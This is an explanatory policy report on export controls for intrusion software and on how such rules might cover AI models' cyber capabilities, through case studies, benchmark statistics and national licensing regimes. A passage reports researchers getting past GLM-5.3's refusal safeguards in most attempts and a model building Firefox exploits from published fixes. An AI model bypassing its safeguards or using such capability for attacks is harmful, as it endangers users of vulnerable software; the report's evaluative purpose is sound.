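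The obstacle was Japan's version of the rules, not the American draft. Timpe and the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, both found Canada's version much clearer, and HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, a history of these controls, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) stress how much discretion each member has in applying the list. Because of that discretion, the same agreed text stopped HP from sponsoring the contest in Japan but not in Canada.

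Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. The contest was still to go ahead, and Ruiu was looking for other sponsors. He also stood by reports that HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017), registration for the 2017 event closed in October, so the initiative had returned to Japan before Wassenaar's members agreed the new exemptions.

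The other named case is that of Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England. Willcox wrote a dissertation on defeating EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes flaws harder to exploit, and removed some of the exploits before publishing it. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that Willcox blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board, so it is hard to know how much the export rules mattered. They should not have prevented publication, because published material was exempt. The case is therefore better evidence of confusion about the rules than of what they prohibited.

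McGuire also told the hearing that Symantec was delaying a product in one country while its lawyers decided what to do, and that other American companies had followed legal advice to pull back from international research. McGuire did not name the product or the companies.

None of these accounts mentions a refused licence or a prosecution. People held back because they, or their lawyers, were unsure what the rules allowed. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), an essay on a security researcher's blog, had predicted roughly this: governments would not have to use their new power over research for it to deter people. Research that never began is hard to count, so the true effect may be larger than the short list of cases suggests. The forecasts of thousands of licences remain untested, as does Mulholland's prediction that frustrated researchers would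 sell flaws on the black market.

### The case for keeping the controls

The backlash put the human rights groups that had campaigned for the controls in a difficult position. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International complained that, whatever officials intended, the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research, and it urged researchers to submit comments. In joint comments that Human Rights Watch also signed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed narrower wording. Rights groups and companies therefore agreed on much of what was wrong with the draft, but some companies doubted that export controls could work for software at all.

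Some people in the security business disagreed with them. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, thought it made sense for the arrangement to cover digital weapons because they play a role in conflicts, but acknowledged how controversial this was among security researchers.

The State Department's main argument was that the controls already worked elsewhere. Van Diepen, a senior department official, said that most other members had applied them for over a year "without apparent controversy" (Van Diepen, 2016, *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*). A colleague put the number of those members at 31. The entries were in the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left governments considerable freedom in how to apply them. Van Diepen took this as a sign that the United States might learn from other members how to avoid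 the problems.

Mulholland's less flattering explanation for the quiet was that most of those countries had no large security industry to harm. Goodwin told the hearing that 81 per cent of the world's security companies were American. The quiet was also not complete. HP had withdrawn from Japan, and British guidance on the entries had also drawn protests, iTnews reported.

Still, VMware's own example partly supports Van Diepen. Mulholland said the company had worked with small European research firms over the previous 12 months. The EU's version of the entries was in force throughout that time, and the reports evidently kept arriving. It is unclear from the testimony whether the researchers had obtained licences, believed they didn't need them, or had never heard of the rules.

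The two sides also disagreed about whether software is too easy to copy for export controls to be worthwhile. Mulholland held up a page containing the 40 lines of code for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used encryption software. Anyone could photocopy it. Van Diepen answered that governments also control exports of dangerous microbes, some of which people can dig up in their own gardens, and still consider the effort worthwhile. The comparison shows that a control can be useful even if some people get around it. It is less relevant to the defenders' complaint about the harm caused by delaying exchanges they have to make every day.

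### Back to Wassenaar

Commerce could have removed its own additions to the rule, such as the presumption of denial. But more than half of the flaw reports that VMware received in 2015 came from people in Wassenaar countries, who would still have been bound by their own governments' rules. Symantec, Microsoft and VMware all asked the US government to renegotiate the 2013 text. That required the consent of all 41 countries that were then members, and Van Diepen warned that many would first ask why the Americans had a problem that they did not.

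On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States would not implement the intrusion-software controls. According to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019), she also promised that American negotiators would try to have the controls deleted. The first attempt, in 2016, failed. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members kept the controls but agreed to exempt some defensive work.

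The most important change exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the entries on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with people who have the same responsibility.

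Another exemption covers software that provides updates with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator, unless it is designed to update intrusion software or the tools that control it. This helps with a case that Bratus had raised, in which an outside firm has to bypass built-in protections to repair old industrial software that its maker has abandoned. The owner's permission, which was not a factor in the 2013 definition, can now determine whether the repair software is exempt.

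By the end of 2017 the members had also adopted the narrower phrase "command and control" in place of "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it. This makes it much easier to distinguish a sandbox that only exchanges data with captured malware from a console that directs spyware. Tools for generating or delivering intrusion software remain on the list.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, welcomed the result. The Commerce Department called it only a first step, and again left out the intrusion-software entries when it updated the US control list in October 2018. The United States did not adopt them until 2021.

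### The same flaw report after 2017

If the United States had applied the new text at once, the researcher in Boston could have sent the German company the full explanation without a licence, because the company was responsible for fixing its software and the researcher was writing to get the flaw fixed. Their later discussions would have qualified too, since the definition includes analysing a flaw together. If the company's patch developers were in India, it could have shared the explanation with them for the same reason, and none of them would have had to promise publication.

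The tool that generates exploits would still need a licence. The exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply to technology, meaning information, and the tool is software. For the same reason, American specialists could send Goodwin's German infrastructure company their analysis of the attack, but they might still need a licence to send it a penetration-testing product.

The exemption is harder to apply to the foreign colleague in the Boston lab. If the two are preparing the report together, the colleague is arguably helping to coordinate the repair. If the colleague is only curious, or is studying the method to design protections against a whole class of attacks, the exemption may not apply. Bratus considered such general research the most valuable for defence, but its purpose is not to resolve one particular flaw. It is similarly unclear whether the exemption covers private courses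 that teach exploit methods to paying security staff.

The definition of disclosure doesn't clearly cover every intermediary. The Zero Day Initiative buys reports of software flaws and passes them to manufacturers, so it can reasonably claim to coordinate repairs. It is less clear whether a broker qualifies if it informs the manufacturer but also sells the details to a government, and a researcher abroad may not know which kind of buyer is asking. The definition also gives little guidance on what a researcher may do when the manufacturer ignores a report. Explaining the flaw to a hospital that uses the software might count as disclosure if the hospital can protect its own machines, but a cautious lawyer could conclude that only the manufacturer can resolve the flaw.

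## Defining AI cyber capability

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list is an obvious starting point for an international limit on AI cyber capability, because most of the Arrangement's 42 participating states already apply it and exporters know how to read it. But its entries on hacking tools were written for products built for a particular job, while AI models can write exploits largely because they are good at writing software in general.

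GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has made defining AI cyber capability a practical problem. In August 2026 Z.ai released it as an "open-weight" model, publishing the numbers it learned in training so that anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. The paper describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model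 for cyber work.

### Three AI products under the Wassenaar list

A general coding model sold as a programming assistant is not itself intrusion software, since nobody designed it to hide from antivirus products or defeat a device's protections. The closest entry, 4.D.4, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. The model can generate an exploit on request, but the same training also enables it to generate a payroll program. Under the American definition, "specially designed" software must have properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function, and a general model may have none. The entry would therefore usually not cover the model, however good it is at breaking into computers.

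The technology entry, 4.E.1.c, covers information for developing intrusion software and does not depend on those words. A model's private answer to a foreign user about getting an exploit past a phone's protections might therefore need a licence. That would control individual answers but not the export of the model itself.

Suppose a security firm fine-tunes the coding model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, and sells the result only to penetration testers. Because 4.D.4 also covers "modified" software, it probably applies if the firm trained the model to write exploits that defeat protections. It probably doesn't apply if the firm trained the model only to find flaws, because a description of a flaw is not intrusion software. A foreign customer could also buy the general model without a licence and fine-tune it in their own country, in which case no listed item would cross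 the border.

GLM-5.3 shows how uncertain the classification can be. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The business site KrASIA reports that it was not a dedicated cybersecurity model and that Z.ai calls its cyber abilities "emergent". Both accounts can be true if hacking exercises were a small part of a broad training programme. A licensing officer would cite Axios's account to classify GLM-5.3 as a cybersecurity model, and the exporter would cite KrASIA's to dispute that.

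The third product is the software that turns a model into an agent. A model on its own only produces text. Agent software gives the model a goal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats until the task is finished. Like a compiler, agent software for everyday programming is not a listed item. If a firm builds agent software to launch exploits and control the code they install, 4.D.4 covers that software about as clearly as it covered Hacking Team's console.

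Controlling agent software would achieve much less than controlling the console did. The console was expensive, its maker was known, and the spyware was of little use without it. Agent software can be short, and a competent programmer, perhaps with the model's help, can write a replacement. The Wassenaar text would therefore apply most clearly to the part an attacker can most easily replace. The list also exempts software in the public domain, so a company could exempt even a purpose-built hacking model by publishing it.

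### Limiting a function: China's draft catalogue

A drafter can avoid some of these difficulties by describing what the technology does and leaving out how its maker designed it. China is considering rules that partly take this approach. On 16 October, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

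The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which companies could still sell abroad with permission. This distinction is sensible because defenders look for flaws all the time and have less need to produce malware. The two abilities also seem partly separable, since Z.ai told KrASIA that GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

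Functional wording can cover a small, specialised tool that a size threshold would miss. It should also stay usable for longer, because "malicious code" will still mean something in ten years. It is harder to apply to general models. Officials can apply such an entry to any model able to write malicious code, which would cover most good coding models, or only to technology developed for that purpose, which brings back the problem with "specially designed". "Malicious" is also ambiguous, because the same program may be malware when a criminal uses it and a legitimate test when a bank's contractor does.

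China's draft controls would be much narrower because the ministry's announcement exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. The published weights therefore appear to fall outside the draft controls, although Z.ai's unpublished training methods might not.

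The rules are less clear about publication. The announcement counts licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as export, and an open-source licence arguably does that worldwide. A company might therefore need permission to publish a new model, or it might avoid the rules by publishing it.

The draft's other exemption is for access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the company's own computers. The draft does not treat this access as an export of the model. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. A hacker abroad could therefore pay to use a Chinese model without receiving any of its technology.

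The catalogue's purpose helps explain these gaps. Global Times cites analysts who speak of national security and of preventing the outflow of core technologies. The draft would also prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Rules with this aim keep Chinese know-how in China, so they protect people elsewhere from hacking only when that know-how is what an attacker lacks.

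The ministry took comments until 15 November. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must also register each transfer, including those already under way, and report the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected price. Chinese officials therefore began recording the trade before the list was final.

### Limiting a measured ability

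A capability threshold avoids arguments about purpose because a model's test score determines whether it is covered, regardless of how its maker markets it.

ExploitBench, one candidate test, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. According to the technology site The Decoder, it uses 41 flaws and grades progress in five tiers. In the top tier, the model can run any command on the target. Mythos Preview reached that tier on 21 of the flaws with occasional human hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on two.

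A model's score depends heavily on what officials decide to count. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own results, but counting only complete successes gives about 12 per cent, as the worked example below shows. The higher figure presumably includes credit for partial progress. The score can also depend on the test set-up. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 points out of 16 with hints and 4.30 when it worked alone through OpenAI's coding agent, while Mythos Preview's average barely changed, from 9.90 to 9.55. A cut-off of 5 points would cover GPT-5.5 only in the set-up with hints.

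GLM-5.3's measured capability varies across other tests. On CyberGym, which asks models to find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors, it scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of the best American models in Z.ai's comparison. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A rule based on CyberGym would therefore treat GLM-5.3 as one of the most dangerous models in the world, while a rule that required success in most of Irregular's scenarios would not apply to it.

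Officials also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards in place, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested another model, Kimi K3, in July, its safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits. A cautious rule would measure what a model can do without its safeguards, at least for open-weight models, which users can retrain.

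AI models quickly outgrow the tests used to measure their cyber capability. Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out, although researchers produced two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on older tests because both scored close to the maximum. A threshold tied to one of those tests would have missed a very large difference in ability. Wassenaar's members revise their lists once a year and by consensus, which is too slow to keep up with changes in the tests. They could agree on a general standard and let a technical body choose the current test, but they would have to trust that body.

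A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several tests, and places the open-weight model GLM-5.3 where the best closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise compared GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If states set a threshold at the level of today's best closed model, they could expect a freely downloadable model to reach it within about half a year, unless the rule stopped its release.

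### A cut-off between two models

If states wanted a rule that covered Mythos Preview but not GLM-5.3, they could set the cut-off at a 13 per cent success rate on ExploitBench. In the reported comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410.

Each result is a sample of what the model would do over many attempts. The standard error measures how much a success rate varies by chance. If the attempts are independent, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. The success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

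| Model | Successes | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 | 12.2% | 1.6 points | 9.0% to 15.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 | 13.7% | 1.7 points | 10.3% to 17.0% |

The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, so chance could easily account for it. If the measured rates were exactly right and officials repeated the test, Mythos Preview would fall below the 13 per cent cut-off about 36 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.3 would rise above it about 30 per cent of the time. Both models would land on the intended side in fewer than half of the repeats. To detect a gap this small reliably, officials would need roughly 8,000 independent attempts for each model, about 20 times as many as this test used.

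Whether the rule covers the models could then depend more on how it treats uncertainty than on the models themselves. If it applied only when the whole interval lay above 13 per cent, it would cover neither model, but if it applied when any part of the interval did, it would cover both. The rule would also need an agreed way of reporting uncertainty, since CAISI's chart for Kimi K3 shows 95 per cent intervals, while its assessment of GLM-5.2 shows standard errors, which make the bars about half as wide.

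The attempts are not fully independent. With 41 flaws in the benchmark, 410 attempts probably means ten at each. A model that exploits a flaw once is likely to manage it again, and one that fails nine times will probably fail the tenth. A model that always succeeded on five of the flaws and never on the other 36 would score exactly 50 out of 410 every time. The result would look stable, but officials would have learned how the model does on only 41 flaws. As an estimate of its success on similar flaws elsewhere, 12.2 per cent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A regulator would learn more from testing more flaws than from repeating attempts at the same ones.

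Success per attempt may also be the wrong measure, because an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has still broken in, provided the failures take little effort and nobody notices them. Counting the flaws a model can exploit at least once in ten attempts would reflect that risk better, but the result would depend on the number of attempts, so the rule would have to specify that number too.

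The ExploitBench counts suggest that the two models belong in the same class on that test. Barry's combined index separates them more, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. States that want to treat the two differently would need a broader set of tests or a difference other than ability, such as Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

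### Limiting compute, size or rank

Officials can measure a model's ability only once the model exists, and testing takes time. They can instead use a proxy, something easier to observe that tends to go with ability. For large models, the Chinese draft uses three proxies, separate from its entries on cyber functions: 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, and parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model's weights.

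A developer can estimate a model's training compute and size before training starts, but cannot apply a functional definition or a test that early. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens, and a model a tenth of the size would need about 83 trillion. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so a model could exceed the size limit while staying far below the compute limit.

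Proxies resemble the parts of the Wassenaar list that engineers find easiest to apply, such as the calculating speed above which a computer needs a licence. States raised that figure in 2013, as ordinary computers became faster and lost their strategic importance. A compute limit meant to contain dangerous ability would have to fall over time, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training. Lowering a limit is politically harder than raising one, because it imposes controls on products that companies already sell freely.

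GLM-5.3 shows that a proxy can miss gains in cyber capability. KrASIA reports that it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had not changed the base model. The improvement came from further training. A parameter limit would have treated the two versions identically, and a compute limit would have registered only the amount of extra training, which is a poor measure of what the model learned from it. Proxies also cover large but harmless models, such as one trained only to predict the weather.

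A top-ten rule doesn't need updating, because the ranking changes as new models are released. But ten models always qualify, even if none is dangerous or fifty are. A model can also drop out of the top ten because competitors have released better ones, while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Rankings also depend on small differences in score and on the benchmark used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, compared with 83.8 for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Axios reports that it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. A top-ten rule better suits a government that wants to keep its leading technology at home than one that is worried about how much harm a model can do.

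A workable rule would probably use compute to determine which developers must submit a model for testing, and test results to determine which restrictions apply. It would also need an entry, defined by function, for small models trained specifically for cyberattacks. This would reduce the number of general models that officials have to test, but it could miss a small general model that is unexpectedly good at hacking.

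### Exempting defence

Wassenaar's 2017 exemptions depend on who receives information and why. They do not cover software classified under 4.D.4, so a firm could not use them to send a model classified that way to a foreign hospital. Extending them to such software would be easy to draft but hard to apply. A report on one flaw is of little further use once everyone has installed the patch, whereas a model can keep looking for flaws in any software, and someone who stole the hospital's copy could use it just as well.

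Exempting tasks instead of recipients has a similar problem. A rule could allow models to find flaws but not to exploit them, much as the Chinese draft distinguishes vulnerability discovery from malicious code. But defenders also need working exploits to decide what to repair first, and a model that can only find flaws still shows attackers where to start.

A published security fix can help attackers before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent releases, for about $1,000 in computing. Skilled people could already do this, but their scarcity gave users some protection while they waited for an update. The experiment also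 helps defenders by showing browser makers that they need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

An exemption for defence is more likely to work when the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. The developer can then check customers' identities, watch for suspicious requests and withdraw access. Anthropic did something like this with Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The method depends on the company's judgement about whom to trust, and a small hospital or a researcher in a poor country may never be invited. The company also learns a good deal about unrepaired flaws in other people's software.

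Once a model's weights are public, no one can check who is using them or withdraw permission, so an exemption can only give defenders a head start. Glasswing's members had about four months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks.

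## Turning a list entry into national licensing

A control-list entry, whether it covers spyware or an AI model, has no legal force until a government writes it into its own rules. Dozens of countries have done this for the intrusion-software entries, and their rules differ in who needs a licence, who decides whether to grant it and how much the public learns about those decisions.

### The American rule of 2021

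The United States added the entries to its own list almost eight years after agreeing to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim rule dated 21 October, used the wording that American negotiators had won in 2017. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and the bureau issued a final version that May.

The American codes closely follow Wassenaar's, so 4.D.4, the entry on software for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, becomes 4D004. The rule also covers systems for searching a national network's traffic, which France had proposed listing in 2013.

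The rule requires a licence to export items under these codes to any destination except Canada, but it also created a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter who meets ACE's conditions can ship the product without applying for a licence or sending the bureau any paperwork. The 2015 draft had almost no exceptions.

*Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the current conditions, which depend on the destination, the buyer and the use.

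The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups. The ACE license exception never covers groups E:1 and E:2, which contain embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. The five D groups contain countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). Government buyers in any D group generally fall outside the exception. Private buyers generally fall outside it only in D:1 or D:5, though banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies there can usually still receive intrusion-related items.

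Whatever the destination, an exporter cannot rely on ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the product to affect a computer system or its data "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The 2013 definition of intrusion software ignored the owner's permission, but this condition makes it relevant at the licensing stage. ACE is therefore of little use to a spyware vendor. Police break into suspects' phones without the owners' permission, so on a plain reading the vendor needs a licence even to sell to a close ally.

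### One product and several buyers

Suppose a Texas firm makes a penetration-testing console and sells it only to customers it has vetted. The console falls under 4D004 because it is not publicly available. An Israeli software company wants to use it to test its own network.

Israel is not in an E group. It is in D:2, D:3 and D:4, but the limit on private buyers applies only to D:1 and D:5. The company is testing its own systems, so the owner has given permission. The Texas firm can therefore send the console without applying for a licence.

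Suppose an Israeli ministry wants the same console, also to test its own network. The ministry is a government buyer in a D group, so the firm has to apply for a licence even though the use is purely defensive. An exception covers Israel, Cyprus and Taiwan, which are in both a D group and A:6, a group that receives somewhat better treatment. Under this exception, their national incident-response teams can receive the console to deal with an attack, but their police can receive only "digital artifacts", meaning traces found on a computer system, and only for certain investigations.

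The table gives the result for other buyers. Its Vietnam entry uses the country groups that Law360 (2022) described, which may have changed since.

| Buyer and use of the console | Does the exporter have to apply? |
|---|---|
| Israeli software company testing its own network | No |
| Israeli ministry testing its own network | Yes |
| Israel's national incident-response team dealing with an attack | No |
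| Israeli phone company, 25 per cent state-owned, testing its own network | Yes |
| Vietnamese software company testing its own network | Yes |
| Vietnamese hospital testing its own network | No, even if the state owns it |
| German police testing their own network | No |
| German police breaking into a suspect's phone | Yes |

The phone company counts as a government buyer because the rule includes utilities in which a state holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. The interim version was vague about such cases. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022), an advisory from an American law firm, explains that the final version added a list of examples in response to confusion.

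The final version also closed a loophole. Products with certain encryption functions come under separate rules with their own exception, so a vendor could have avoided ACE's conditions by adding encryption to its console. The bureau therefore added ACE's test of the owner's permission to the encryption exception for several kinds of product, including network penetration tools.

ACE resolves some of the objections to the 2015 draft. In Microsoft's example, a German infrastructure company had to wait while American specialists got a licence, but under ACE the specialists could send their tools at once. A professor in Boston could explain an exploit to most foreign students, but would still need a licence to explain it to a student from Iran unless the two were working on a flaw report. The 2017 exemption for such reports is part of the technology entry itself, so it applies to any recipient.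 An American researcher can therefore send the Israeli ministry an explanation of a flaw for repair without a licence, but not the console.

The bureau expected the rule to generate 170 licence applications a year. Google alone had predicted thousands under the 2015 draft, which was a different rule, but the bureau's estimate has a weak basis. For 120 of the applications, the bureau counted 2020 shipments to D:1 or D:5 countries under existing codes. It had no data for the new codes, so it estimated the other 50 by applying percentages to the total value of American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. Neither method would reliably count an engineer's emails to a colleague abroad, which were what Google had worried about.

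Arnold & Porter expected the final changes to have little effect on most companies' daily business, but warned that working through the rules could cause damaging delays, particularly for the victim of an attack.

### The European regulation and its catch-all

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so Italian and German vendors work from the same control list, but each government decides its own vendors' licence applications. An individual licence covers one exporter and one buyer, while a global licence can cover several products or countries. The terms of global licences vary from state to state.

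The 2021 version of the regulation added the catch-all for unlisted surveillance tools. It applies to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunications systems. Such an item needs a licence if it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Officials can tell an exporter that an item may be intended for such a use. An exporter that learns this through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

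The catch-all is weak because exporters have little reason to look for warning signs. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out that the regulation leaves much of the work to the company that wants the sale. Guidelines from October 2024 describe warning signs, such as a product's past use in abuses, but do not oblige exporters to search for them. Germany's export office is stricter, and its leaflet for companies warns that "passivity does not protect" an exporter who ignores obvious signs. Member states can also extend the catch-all to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion, so the duty may differ between EU countries. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects these and other national measures because exporters can't learn what each state requires from the regulation alone.

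The guidelines name facial recognition, location trackers and video surveillance as unlisted products that may deserve attention, so the catch-all can cover technology that Wassenaar has never discussed. But it would not usually cover a general AI model, because it depends on the words "specially designed", as Wassenaar's software entry does.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Most concerned systems for intercepting telecommunications, and only 18 concerned intrusion software.

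| Cyber-surveillance items | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

For other dual-use goods, governments refused 487 transactions in 2024 and granted 18,549 individual licences, which suggests a refusal rate of about 2.6 per cent. Officials therefore seem somewhat more cautious about surveillance tools, but they still approve nearly all the sales that companies apply to make. This could be because officials are lenient or because vendors don't apply for sales they expect officials to block, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

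More detailed figures would help, and the regulation appears to require them, since it calls for information on applications by item, issuing state and destination. But under guidelines the Commission published in January 2024, member states report items and destinations separately. The published figures therefore show that 18 applications concerned intrusion software and that all the applications together involved 71 destinations, but not where the intrusion software was going. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that fuller tables might identify the companies. Human Rights Watch replies that the law requires neither company nor product names, and that the drafters wanted the public to be able to connect products with countries.

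### Israel's defence licences

Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the Wassenaar list under very different law. Its Defense Export Control Law of 2007 gives the Defence Ministry authority over exports of military equipment and of dual-use items for military and security customers. Defence officials therefore decide whether to license spyware exports to a foreign police force or intelligence agency, while the Economy Ministry handles dual-use exports for civilian customers.

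An Israeli vendor needs a marketing licence to promote a product to a foreign customer, and later an export licence to deliver it. The marketing licence lets officials review the deal before a contract exists and before a refusal would embarrass a foreign government. American and European vendors of dual-use software can generally negotiate a sale before applying for a licence.

The extra step did not prevent abuse. NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware under Israeli licences, and in July 2021 journalists began to report that customers had used it against dozens of reporters and activists. A year earlier, a Tel Aviv court had rejected a petition backed by Amnesty International to cancel NSO's export licence. The court found that the petitioners had not proved their case and that the defence ministry's process was rigorous. Outsiders had little chance of proving such a case, because the ministry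 keeps its licensing decisions secret. The ministry also promotes Israeli arms exports, so it has reasons both to approve a sale and to refuse it.

Officials tightened the system after the Pegasus reports. In November 2021 the Israeli press reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries to which firms could sell cyber products from 102 to 37. In December the ministry published a new declaration in which purchasing governments had to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. The ministry specified that criticising a government was neither. Israel could make these changes within weeks, and a later government could reverse them just as quickly, because no other country had to agree.

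### What licensing did in practice

Italy's treatment of Hacking Team shows how much discretion national officials have under a shared control list. In autumn 2014, before the EU's version of the intrusion-software entries took effect, the Italian economy ministry froze the company's exports on human rights grounds. The ministry used an older catch-all power that covered unlisted goods. Hacking Team lobbied the government, and the ministry soon let it resume exports.

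In the spring of 2015, with the new entries in force, the ministry granted Hacking Team a global authorisation for dozens of countries, so the company did not need a separate decision for each sale. Officials already had reason to be careful, because Human Rights Watch had reported in 2014 that Ethiopia's government was using the company's spyware against opposition members and journalists abroad. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, which exposed its customers and its lobbying.

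The ministry revoked Hacking Team's global authorisation at the end of March 2016. Italian press reports linked the decision to the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, which had caused a dispute with Egypt. The company could still sell inside the EU and apply for individual licences elsewhere. The control list entry did not change, so the stricter treatment came entirely from a change in the ministry's judgement.

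In 2019 four civil society groups, including Reporters Without Borders and netzpolitik.org, filed a criminal complaint in Germany accusing the spyware vendor FinFisher of selling without a licence. Researchers had found its spyware on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Investigators searched FinFisher's offices and other premises in October 2020, and its companies filed for insolvency in early 2022. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with deliberately evading the licence requirement. The charges concerned a contract with Turkey's intelligence service, worth about €5 million, that prosecutors dated to January 2015.

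The charges came more than eight years after the contract. The licensing office can't review a sale if the vendor never applies for a licence, and the case began only when researchers found a copy of the spyware. The list entry still mattered because it made selling the spyware without a licence a crime in itself under German law. Without it, prosecutors would have had to find some other offence in a sale to a foreign government agency.

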